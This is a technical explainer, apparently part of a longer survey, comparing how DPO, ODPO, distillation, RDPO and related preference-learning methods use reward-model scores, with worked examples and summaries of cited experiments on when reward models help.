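Let g be the gap between the reward model's scores for the two completions, and h the gap between their implicit rewards under the policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(h). If g is 0.2 for one pair and 3 for another, DPO gives the pairs equal weight at the first step, when h is zero for both, while the gradient of a squared loss, (g − h)², with respect to h is 15 times larger for the second pair.

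The two losses continue to differ as training proceeds. On the narrow pair, the squared loss stops increasing h once it reaches 0.2. At that point DPO's gradient still has a weight of 0.45, almost as large as at the start, and DPO keeps widening the gap unless similar pairs with the opposite label counteract it.

The next table compares five losses on these two pairs. Each pair's pull is the size of the loss's slope with respect to h at the first step. Only the ratio between the two pulls matters when comparing losses, since the developer sets the learning rate separately.

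| Loss | Formula | Pull at g = 0.2 | Pull at g = 3 | Ratio | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(h) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | No finite value |
| Margin equal to the gap | −log σ(h − g) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 | No finite value |
| Margin equal to the log of the gap | −log σ(h − log g) | 0.17 | 0.75 | 4.5 | No finite value |
| Soft label | −σ(g) log σ(h) − σ(−g) log σ(−h) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9.1 | h = g |
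| Squared | (g − h)² | 0.40 | 6.00 | 15 | h = g |

A higher ratio can be a disadvantage when the reward model wrongly gives a few pairs enormous gaps, because those pairs can dominate training under the squared loss. Under the soft-label loss, the pull of a single pair never exceeds 1, however large its gap.

### Using the score only to choose pairs

Some methods use scores to build the training set and then train on binary labels. SLiC-HF ranks its samples by score and then discards the size of the score, while RSO uses the size only to decide which samples to accept. Selection can still preserve some of the information in the scores. If a developer pairs the highest-scoring of several samples with the lowest, one sample is clearly better in most pairs, so a binary label is less misleading.

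When two completions have equal scores, a dataset of binary labels has to name a winner or leave the pair out. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports such ties in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. The soft-label and squared losses can use these pairs as they are, because with g = 0 both losses train the policy to keep the supervised policy's relative preference between the two completions.

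### The score as a margin

SLiC requires the preferred completion to lead by the same margin δ in every pair. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, let the margin depend on the pair. Their method, ODPO, uses the loss

loss = −log σ(h − α f(g))

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the margin. At α = 0 the loss is the same as DPO's. They derive it by adding random noise to each implicit reward. DPO maximises the probability that the preferred completion's noisy reward is higher, and ODPO maximises the probability that it is higher by at least the margin.

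In their main experiments, f is the logarithm and α is 1, which gives

loss = log(1 + g · e^(−h))

A gap g below 1 produces a negative margin, so the loss allows the worse completion to score slightly higher than the better one. As g approaches zero, the pair's effect on training disappears.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave negative reviews a reward between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones a reward between 1.5 and 2. The rewards of two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, which makes the margin −0.69 or lower, while a positive and a negative review get a margin between 0 and 0.69. Here the score mainly reduces the influence of pairs in which both reviews have the same sentiment.

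Amini and colleagues trained policies with each method at 14 values of β and sampled reviews from every policy twice, for 28 results per method. They looked for the results that no other result beat on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all of these came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. In a second experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to produce less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half while DPO barely reduced it. At 10,000 pairs DPO had nearly caught up, and 57% of the best results came from ODPO. The extra information in the score seems to help most when there are few pairs.

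Both experiments measured success with the same kind of automatic score that had set the margins, which favors ODPO. A third experiment used seven-point human ratings of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies on 100 posts. ODPO's win rate against DPO was 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% at five sampling temperatures, an average of 53.6%. With 100 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are only weak evidence that ODPO is better on summaries.

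The choice of f also changed the results. Policies reached a reward of about 0.8 on film reviews at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm, but only at about 1 with the unscaled gap as the margin. Larger values of α gave higher rewards but moved the policy further from its starting point. The developer therefore has two more settings to choose, f and α, and neither follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

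### The score as a soft label

A soft label replaces "the first completion won" with "the first completion wins with probability p". The policy then minimises

loss = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

which has its minimum where σ(h) = p. If p comes from a reward model, p = σ(g) and the minimum lies at h = g. This is the loss that DPO would have on average if many judges voted on the same pair and their votes matched the reward model's estimate.

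The probability can also come directly from a person's grading. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a version for reward models that assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". These correspond to score gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. They object that nothing in the data justifies these numbers and developers have to choose new ones whenever the grading scale changes.

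Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), from the technical report on the language model Nemotron-4 340B, is closely related. It minimises the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the policy's preference probability and the other with the probability implied by the scores. If the scores' probability comes first in the divergence, the result is the soft-label loss minus a constant. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, write it with the policy's probability first. Both versions reach zero at h = g, but they approach it differently. The slope of the second is

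σ(h) · σ(−h) · (h − g)

so its initial pull is proportional to the gap, as with the squared loss. The pull fades when the policy is confidently wrong. For g = 3 it is 0.75 at h = 0 and only 0.02 at h = −6. This may help to explain why Viano and colleagues found the method difficult to tune, although they attribute the difficulty to a lack of smoothness in the loss.

### The score as a regression target

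Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy to reproduce the reward model's gaps. Distillation usually means training one model to copy another's outputs. Here the policy's implicit reward copies the explicit one:

loss = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) + β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))]²

This is (g − h)² written out. The pair needs no label, because swapping the two completions changes the sign of both gaps, which leaves the square unchanged.

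If the loss is zero for every pair of possible completions, the implicit and explicit rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. The policy must then be the optimal one for the objective that PPO also optimizes. Fisch and colleagues prove this for any finite, deterministic reward, whether or not it follows the Bradley–Terry model. The proof requires the training pairs to cover every completion, as the theory of DPO does. On a limited dataset, the loss fixes only the difference in implicit reward between the two completions in each collected pair, and the probabilities of both can still fall.

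IPO is a special case of distillation, because setting g to ½ for every pair gives β² times the IPO loss. Both methods have finite targets, but IPO uses the same target for narrow and clear wins, while distillation sets one for each pair.

Distillation keeps much of DPO's convenience. A developer can score all the completions once, in parallel, before training the policy. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, and it isn't needed after training.

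#### The scale of the scores

A squared loss depends on the units of the score. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3 means a preference probability of 95%, but a gap of 3 on a ten-point rating scale does not correspond to a specific probability. Multiplying all scores by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10, so a β that works with one reward model can be far too small for another. Fisch and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 100.

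Dividing all score gaps by their standard deviation over the dataset puts different reward models on a common scale and preserves the gaps' relative sizes. Normalising within each prompt, however, can remove the information the score was meant to add. For example, three answers to one prompt might score 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and three answers to another might score 2, 5 and 8. Subtracting each prompt's average and dividing by its standard deviation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so narrow wins look the same as clear ones. This is useful only if the difference in spread was an artefact, for example because the reward model spreads its scores more widely on code than on poetry.

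#### Scores and labels on the same pairs

Fisch and colleagues compared distillation with DPO and IPO on identical completions. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used it both to relabel the comparisons and to evaluate the final policies. They drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For distillation, they trained a new reward model on the same 30,000 labels, so distillation used no information unavailable to DPO.

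Distillation beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin when the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, and also when it won in more than 60%. In the relabelled data as a whole, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs, so the clearest gains came from training sets that misrepresented the oracle's preferences about length.

On data without an artificial bias, the score hardly mattered. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared policies trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their head-to-head comparisons, and the rest were ties. Against the supervised policy, distillation won 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. This is the most direct test of replacing a label with a reward model's score, and it suggests that the size of the score adds little when the pairs are already representative.

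#### Regression on fresh completions

REBEL applies the same squared loss online, to completions that the policy generates during training. Scores help here even if the original pairs are unbiased. Accurate scores show a small gap between two completions immediately, whereas a binary label drawn from a 55% preference is close to a coin flip, and it takes about 400 such labels to put the estimated share two standard errors above 50%.

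The advantage is clearest in the model that Kim and colleagues use to analyse repeated DPO, in which the policy depends on a fixed list of features and training changes only their weights. With exact scores, each pair gives one linear equation for the weights, so it takes only as many independent pairs as there are features to determine them all, whereas binary labels narrow them down gradually. For more general policies, Kim and colleagues prove that distillation converges faster than DPO when the scores contain no noise, because it avoids the randomness of the labels. They also found that distillation worked better on fresh completions than on old ones. However, exact scores are a strong assumption. If the scores come from a reward model, they already contain the effects of noise in the human labels, which repeated scoring doesn't average out.

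#### Adding a preference term

The method of Nath and colleagues, DRDO, combines a regression on score gaps with a separate term for the binary preference. They add a small output layer to the policy that predicts a reward for each completion. Writing s for this predicted reward, the loss is

loss = [g − (s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l))]² − a(1 − p_w)^b · log(π(y_w | x) / (1 − π(y_l | x)))

where a and b are settings and p_w = σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)). The second term raises the probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the other, with less weight once the policy clearly favours the preferred one. DRDO uses no reference model.

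In DRDO, the squared term trains the added layer to predict the gap, so the score affects what the policy writes only through the parameters that this layer shares with the rest of the network. In ordinary distillation, the squared term directly determines the ratio of the two completions' probabilities. DRDO's preference term doesn't depend on the size of g, so it keeps training the policy on a near-tie until the policy separates the two completions. In ODPO with a logarithmic margin, near-ties have little effect on training.

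Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO won 81% of its comparisons with DPO and 78% of those with a version of distillation that uses several reward models. DRDO's lead over DPO was much smaller when each was compared with human-written summaries, which won 52.8% of the time against DRDO and 58.5% against DPO. On AlpacaEval, DRDO beat DPO 61.6% of the time. The researchers also report win rates above 70% on UltraFeedback for their larger models, but the judge there was the reward model that had supplied the training scores.

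DRDO is designed to handle uncertain preferences. To test this, separate policies were trained on pairs with high and low annotator confidence. DRDO's win rate over DPO was 79.1% after training on the confident pairs and 79.8% after training on the uncertain ones. These similar win rates suggest that DRDO's advantage comes more from a general difference between the methods than from better use of preference strength. DRDO differs from DPO in its reference model, its weighting and its added layer, and any of these could contribute.

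A small ablation suggests that the scores help. On 40 prompts, the full method beat a version without the regression term 85% to 15% and a version without the preference term 90% to 10%.

### The score as part of the prompt

Training on reward-augmented data leaves the loss unchanged and puts the score in the prompt. Suppose two answers to a question score 8 and 5. The developer makes two training pairs from them. In one, the prompt requests quality 8 and the first answer is preferred. In the other, the prompt requests quality 5 and the second answer is preferred. After training, the developer adds a request for the highest quality to users' prompts. The policy learns what distinguishes levels of quality, and training doesn't always lower the probability of a decent answer that lost to a better one.

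Reward scores have no fixed zero point, which is a problem for methods that put the score in the prompt. The reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each question, so "quality 7" can mean something different each time. A fixed cut-off for keeping samples, such as the one in ReST, has the same weakness. The margin, soft-label and squared losses avoid it because they use only the difference between the scores of two completions for the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

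Quantiles can make scores easier to compare across prompts. The developer samples, say, 20 completions from the supervised policy for each prompt and replaces each score with the share of those samples that scored lower. A good legal answer with a score of 3 might then get 0.90, and a mediocre cooking answer with a score of 7 only 0.30. Quantiles don't depend on the scale of the scores, because they stay the same as long as the order does. But they measure quality relative to what the supervised policy can write, so if all 20 legal answers are wrong, the least bad one still gets a high quantile. Like a ranking, they also discard the distance between neighbouring answers.

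### Adding ratings to the labels

A reward model's score is estimated from labels the developer already has. A rating from another evaluator adds information, so a method that uses ratings may improve on DPO for a different reason than one that uses reward-model scores. Viano and colleagues study datasets in which each pair has both a preference label and a rating gap, and the two can disagree.

Their first method, RDPO, starts from the usual objective but adds the rating to the reward, with a weight of β/β₁. Here β₁ measures distrust of the ratings, so a smaller value gives them more influence. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this combined reward gives

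loss = −log σ(h − (β/β₁) · g)

where g is now the rating gap. This has the same form as ODPO with an unscaled margin, reached by a different argument, and the argument gives the margin a clearer meaning. The policy should prefer a completion both for what the label reveals about it and for its rating.

Their second method, ML-RDPO, treats the label and the rating gap as two independent measurements of the same underlying gap. If the rating has normally distributed errors with variance V, the most probable policy minimises

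loss = −log σ(h) + (g − h)² / (2V)

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss. A pair without a rating uses only the first term, whereas RDPO needs a rating for every pair.

#### How much ratings can help in theory

The theoretical case for ratings is that binary labels carry little information about large reward gaps. Let R be the largest possible reward. Leaving out constants and a factor for coverage, the upper bound on the number of pairs ML-RDPO needs for a given accuracy grows with the smaller of e^R · R², which applies to labels alone, and R² + V, which applies to ratings. For R = 5 and V = 1, these are about 3,710 and 26, so the bound for labels alone is about 140 times as high. The numbers of pairs actually needed may differ much less.

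The gain depends on how accurate the ratings are. For RDPO, Viano and colleagues define the rating error as the average squared difference between the rating gap and the judge's true reward gap. Their bound on the policy's shortfall depends on the smaller of this error and the corresponding error term for DPO. The policy can learn faster than with DPO if the ratings are accurate, and should do no worse if they are poor.

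That protection requires setting β₁ to β times the rating error divided by DPO's error term. For example, if the rating error is a quarter of DPO's, β₁ should be β/4. Developers rarely know either error, so they have to tune β₁ by experiment.

#### What happened in training

Viano and colleagues found that RDPO, ML-RDPO and RPO, which use both preference labels and ratings, did better than DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only labels, and plain distillation, which uses only ratings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one.

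The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers tried five values each of β₁ and V on Zephyr and applied the best to the other two models, while most of the competing methods ran with standard settings. RDPO also changes how far the policy can move. If the ratings matched the judge's reward exactly, combining them with the labels would give the optimal policy for a penalty of ββ₁/(β + β₁). With the chosen values, β = β₁ = 0.1, this penalty is 0.05, half the one used for DPO. Some of RDPO's lead could come from the weaker penalty, and a DPO run at β = 0.05 would help separate that effect from the effect of the ratings.

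Tests with corrupted ratings confirmed that the weight given to ratings has to match their accuracy. Viano and colleagues swapped the two completions' ratings in 10% and then 30% of the pairs. Llama's performance hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10 but fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40, which gives the rating gap four times as much weight. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect. When only half the pairs had ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B.

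### Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer

Annotators can rate the strength of a preference themselves. For Llama 2, Meta asked them to choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". It tried subtracting a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0, respectively, from the score gap in the reward model's loss. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 instead. Like the soft labels described above, these numbers are guesses about how far apart the grades are.

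Afsharrad and colleagues learn the distances from the data using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps into one interval per grade, and the annotator's choice depends, with some noise, on where the gap g lies. The probability that the grade falls below a threshold ζ is σ(ζ − g).

For example, seven grades from −3 to +3 could have thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. For a score gap of 2, the model then gives the top grade a probability of 27%, the second 35% and the third 20%. The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other completion. Training adjusts the thresholds and scores together to maximize the probability of the observed grades.

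The experiments used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset, on two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

| Use of the grades | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
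| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric around zero | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks, but they beat all three alternatives in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons. The best fixed method also varied from case to case, so a developer can't count on getting the average lead of 1 to 2 points over the strongest alternative with a particular model.

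#### Checking the size of the gaps

These benchmarks test only which of two answers scores higher, so they don't measure calibration, which depends on the size of the gap between the scores. If a reward model is calibrated, judges choose the favoured answer in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% probability. A developer can check this by grouping held-out comparisons by their predicted probability. If judges agree only 80% of the time where the model predicts 95%, dividing all the gaps by 2.1 corrects them without changing the order of the answers. A gap of 2.94, which corresponds to 95%, becomes about 1.39, which corresponds to 80%. A single divisor can't correct gaps that are too large on one topic and too small on another.

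The Bradley–Terry loss tends to produce overconfidence because it keeps falling as the score gaps on correctly ordered pairs grow. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that a loss with learned thresholds also keeps falling when the scores and thresholds grow together, and they add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on HelpSteer2 from Llama-3.1-8B, put the wrong answer first in 433 RewardBench pairs, by an average of 3.8 and sometimes by as much as 20. A gap of 20 corresponds to odds of about 485 million to one, which no set of human comparisons could justify. A model trained on the same data from the same base model, but with learned thresholds, made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. Fewer errors mean that it ranked answers better, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds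 may have shrunk all the scores, including those for correctly ordered pairs.

A test on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons avoids this problem by measuring how well each reward model predicts the annotators' grades. For the three older methods, the researchers froze each finished reward model and fitted thresholds to its score gaps, which corrects for differences in scale.

| Training of the reward model | Exact grade | Within one grade |
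|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Fixed margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scores and thresholds trained together | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Fitting thresholds afterwards did not recover the annotators' grades, so the older models' score gaps were wrong in more than their scale. Even the best method missed the exact grade in seven cases out of ten. A loss that treats each gap as an exact target would pass these errors on to the policy.

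Learned thresholds work well even when annotators grade too harshly or too generously. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every grade by one step, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original grades, because the thresholds could adjust to the shift. Replacing a quarter of the grades at random also had little effect. All of these tests concern reward models, and the researchers did not train policies on the resulting scores.

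## Why a reward model can help when it is trained on the same pairs

Reward-model training and direct training use the same human preference pairs, so if the reward model leads to a better policy, the improvement must come from something other than extra human data.

### The objection from information theory

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state the problem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Nothing computed from a dataset alone can contain more information about another quantity than the dataset itself does. Fitting a reward model to labelled pairs can therefore lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Sampling completions from the policy adds none either, because no person judges them. With unlimited computing power, a developer could calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without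 drawing any samples.

The inequality covers only information that comes from the pairs. A reward model built on a larger language model can also contribute what that model learned in pre-training. In the main SLiC-HF and RSO experiments, for example, the labeller was much larger than the policy. The inequality also does not determine how many pairs each method needs to make use of the information in them.

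### When both procedures give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model makes no difference. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy, so a policy scores a completion by its log-probability, log π(y | x). It assumes the following:

- The reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. Every function the reward model can represent equals log π for some policy that the policy network can represent, and the reverse.
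- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The second stage maximises the average score plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy takes the place of the KL penalty, with β = 1.

In the proof, direct training and reward modelling minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they produce the same function, and the reward model's score for each completion is its log-probability under the directly trained policy. The optimal policy in the second training stage has probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score. The exponential of a log-probability is the original probability, so this is the same policy that direct training produces. For example, if direct training gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the best policy for those scores again gives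 them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A second theorem covers DPO with a reference policy. DPO fits log(π / π_ref), while the reward model still fits functions of the form log π, so the two may no longer be able to express the same rewards. The theorem therefore also assumes that the policy network can represent the best of all possible policies for each loss. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores then gives the same policy as DPO.

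Neither theorem requires many pairs or good coverage. But when several functions fit the pairs equally well, the theorems establish only that both procedures have the same set of solutions, not which solution a particular training run reaches. With one label per pair, a flexible network may also have no finite optimum, and developers usually stop training after one or a few passes through the data.

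### A gap that the theorems don't predict

Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They fine-tuned each model on the reference summaries, then used the human preference pairs to train both a policy with DPO and a reward model. The reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy and had one extra layer, so it contained no knowledge from a larger network.

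Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss with the same settings in every arm. In the arms with a reward model, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair. They call this online DPO, but the policy generated all its samples before that round of training began, as in SLiC-HF and RSO. Training used only which summary scored higher, not by how much, so the size of the score can't explain any difference between the arms.

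GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 test posts. These win rates, averaged over three training runs, come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human pairs, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human pairs, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
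| DPO on relabelled samples from the supervised policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on human pairs, then on relabelled samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on relabelled samples gave a win rate about 6 points higher than training on human pairs, at both sizes and with the same number of training steps. At the smaller size, following DPO with a round of training on relabelled samples also beat a second pass through the human pairs by 7 points. A single win rate on 600 posts has a sampling error of about 2 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The size of the gap is less certain, because another version of the paper reports a lead of 10–12 points in a test with different amounts of data.

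Swamy and colleagues also measured success without GPT-4o, by combining how well a policy fits the human pairs with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Training on a round of relabelled samples after DPO improved this measure too, so direct training had not reached the optimum of the objective that both procedures share, contrary to what the theorems assume.

### Regularisation, computation and wider data

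One possible cause is weaker regularisation, which is how Song and colleagues explained DPO's greater need for coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as in HyPO, doesn't make it perform as well as online methods, and SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. They also point out that all their experimental arms used the same regulariser. This argument is weaker, because the penalty in the DPO loss acts only on the completions in the training pairs, and those differed between the arms. In the last row of the table, the reference was also the DPO-trained policy instead of the supervised one, so the final policy could move further from the supervised policy.

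Extra samples might instead make the optimum easier to find, even if they contain no new information. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added relabelled samples for the prompts in the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs, but the win rate barely changed. This result also makes it less likely that the larger number of pairs explains the benefit of relabelling in the RSO experiments, although those used other models and a larger labeller.

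Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The best public ones are trained on a wider range of completions than most datasets for direct training contain, and the human pairs in this experiment came from many policies. Swamy and colleagues therefore repeated the whole procedure on a narrower dataset, in which the supervised policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Relabelling samples from the supervised policy now gave about the same result as direct training, but relabelling samples from the DPO-trained policy still gave a better one. They take the second result as evidence that a reward model can help without varied data.

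With the narrower dataset, the supervised policy wrote the completions in both arms, so the arms differed mainly in the labeller, and this had little effect. Results improved when a newer policy wrote the completions. This fits Tang and colleagues' conclusion that sampling from the current policy is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that the conclusion lacks a mechanism, since the labels on the new samples contain no information that wasn't in the original pairs, but they have no experiment that rules it out.

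### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a generation–verification gap as the explanation, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a model can judge a route just by checking whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it has to learn which way to turn at every point to produce one.

The hypothesis also assumes that large neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both, which seems to be true. If the true reward is simple, the reward model can find a good approximation from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then uses this approximation to train a policy. Together, the two steps search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all the policies the network can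 represent.

A third theorem shows that if the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward, and training is exact, the two-stage procedure finds the policy that best fits the pairs among those optimal policies. A direct method restricted to the same policies would do equally well, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose that restriction without first fitting a reward model.

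This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the reward model adds no evidence about preferences. Its bias towards simple functions rules out many policies that fit the pairs, which helps only if the true reward is simple. The theorem doesn't show that the true reward is simple, or that a trained reward model stays within the simple functions.

#### Why the policy has more to learn

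A policy and a reward can be equivalent and still differ in complexity. The policy generates one token at a time, so it has to account for how each partial answer is likely to continue.

Suppose the supervised policy can open an answer in two ways. After the first opening it reaches the correct answer half of the time, and after the second it does so one time in ten. A correct answer has a reward of 2 and a wrong one 0, with β = 1. The reward model only has to recognise a correct answer. The optimal policy also has to prefer the first opening, whose value is the logarithm of the average exponential reward over its continuations:

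first opening: log(0.5 · e² + 0.5 · e⁰) = 1.43

second opening: log(0.1 · e² + 0.9 · e⁰) = 0.49

The difference of 0.94 means that the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's is 2.6 times as high under the optimal policy as it was before training. A policy needs values like these for every partial answer, and they depend on both the reward and the supervised policy. DPO scores completions with the policy's own probabilities, so it has to learn these values from the pairs. An explicit reward model does not have to learn them, because it scores only finished answers.

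#### Evidence for the hypothesis

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues had policies write up to 25 summaries per post and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best one. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model chose about as well as one as large as the policy. For a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a larger reward model brought no visible improvement, but increasing the size of the policy did help. Earlier evidence on the same task is less favourable, since Zhao and colleagues found that small T5 models didn't train reliably as labellers.

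When models of the same size were trained on the same pairs, the explicit reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, with or without a reference policy. The hypothesis predicts this, because the implicit versions have a harder function to learn.

This explanation also predicts that a reward model's advantage should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such cases with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

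In the first experiment, the policy wrote two-word summaries. Such short outputs need little planning, and the policy follows almost directly from the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also supplied the reference summaries for the test. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round on relabelled samples added only 1.3 points, bringing it to 23.2%. The same extra round had added 9.6 points on full-length summaries.

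In the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human reference summary appears, in the same order, in the generated one. Computing it requires the reference summary for each post, and a model that had that summary could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, and a further round on relabelled samples scored 0.352. A second pass of DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

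Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A reward model without access to the reference summary can't predict ROUGE-L accurately on new posts, so its labels may have been inaccurate. Two-word summaries can't vary much, so fresh samples may add little to a training set. A better test would use a task where labels are accurate and answers vary, but judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

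The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with enough human pairs, because the data would eventually determine the whole policy. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed roughly constant. They infer that summarisation needs far more pairs than the dataset contains. They may be right, but then the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the prediction.

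### When one of the models is too limited

The equivalence theorems assume that the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this assumption fails. In the paper, a network's model class is the set of functions it can represent, and the class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the function that training is meant to find.

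Shi and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for its scores. They assume an unlimited number of pairs sampled from the reference policy, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and exact optimisation. They measure each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. They also include a version of online DPO where the true judge labels the policy's new samples. These labels add new information about preferences, unlike those in Swamy and colleagues' online DPO, which come from the reward model.

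| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO and online DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, but both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO are equal; online DPO can beat both |
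| No | No, and one class is larger | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

#### A policy class that is too weak

The proofs use an example with three answers, A, B and C. The true reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The reference policy gives all three the same probability, and β = 0.1.

If C lies halfway between A and B in the features the policy uses, C's log-probability must be the average of theirs, plus a constant. The policy can make A more likely than B or the reverse, but it can't make C less likely while keeping A and B equally likely.

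People choose A over B half the time, and they prefer each to C equally often. Any step that favours A over B makes the policy's prediction for that pair worse. It also improves the fit to "A beats C" but worsens the fit to "B beats C" by at least as much. The DPO loss is therefore lowest when all three answers remain equally likely, with an average reward of 0.67 and no KL penalty.

RLHF can learn the correct rewards here because its reward class is expressive enough to represent them. Its policy can then choose A almost every time, which ignores the tie between A and B but avoids C. The reward is close to 1 and the KL penalty is 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11, so the total is about 0.89. When the policy class is limited, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies, because RLHF maximizes reward minus the KL penalty while DPO fits the policy to the comparisons.

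#### A reward class that is too weak

Suppose instead that the policy can represent any probabilities, but the reward model must give C the average of its scores for A and B. By the same symmetry, the reward model fits the comparisons best when it gives all three answers the same score. Reinforcement learning on these equal scores returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.67.

DPO fits the unrestricted policy directly. That policy gives A and B a probability of almost one half each and makes C very rare. Its reward is close to 1, and subtracting the penalty of 0.04 leaves a total of 0.96.

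| Limited model | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Reward model | 0.96 | 0.67 |

If both models had this limitation, both methods would return the reference policy, as the equivalence theorem predicts.

#### Which limit is more common

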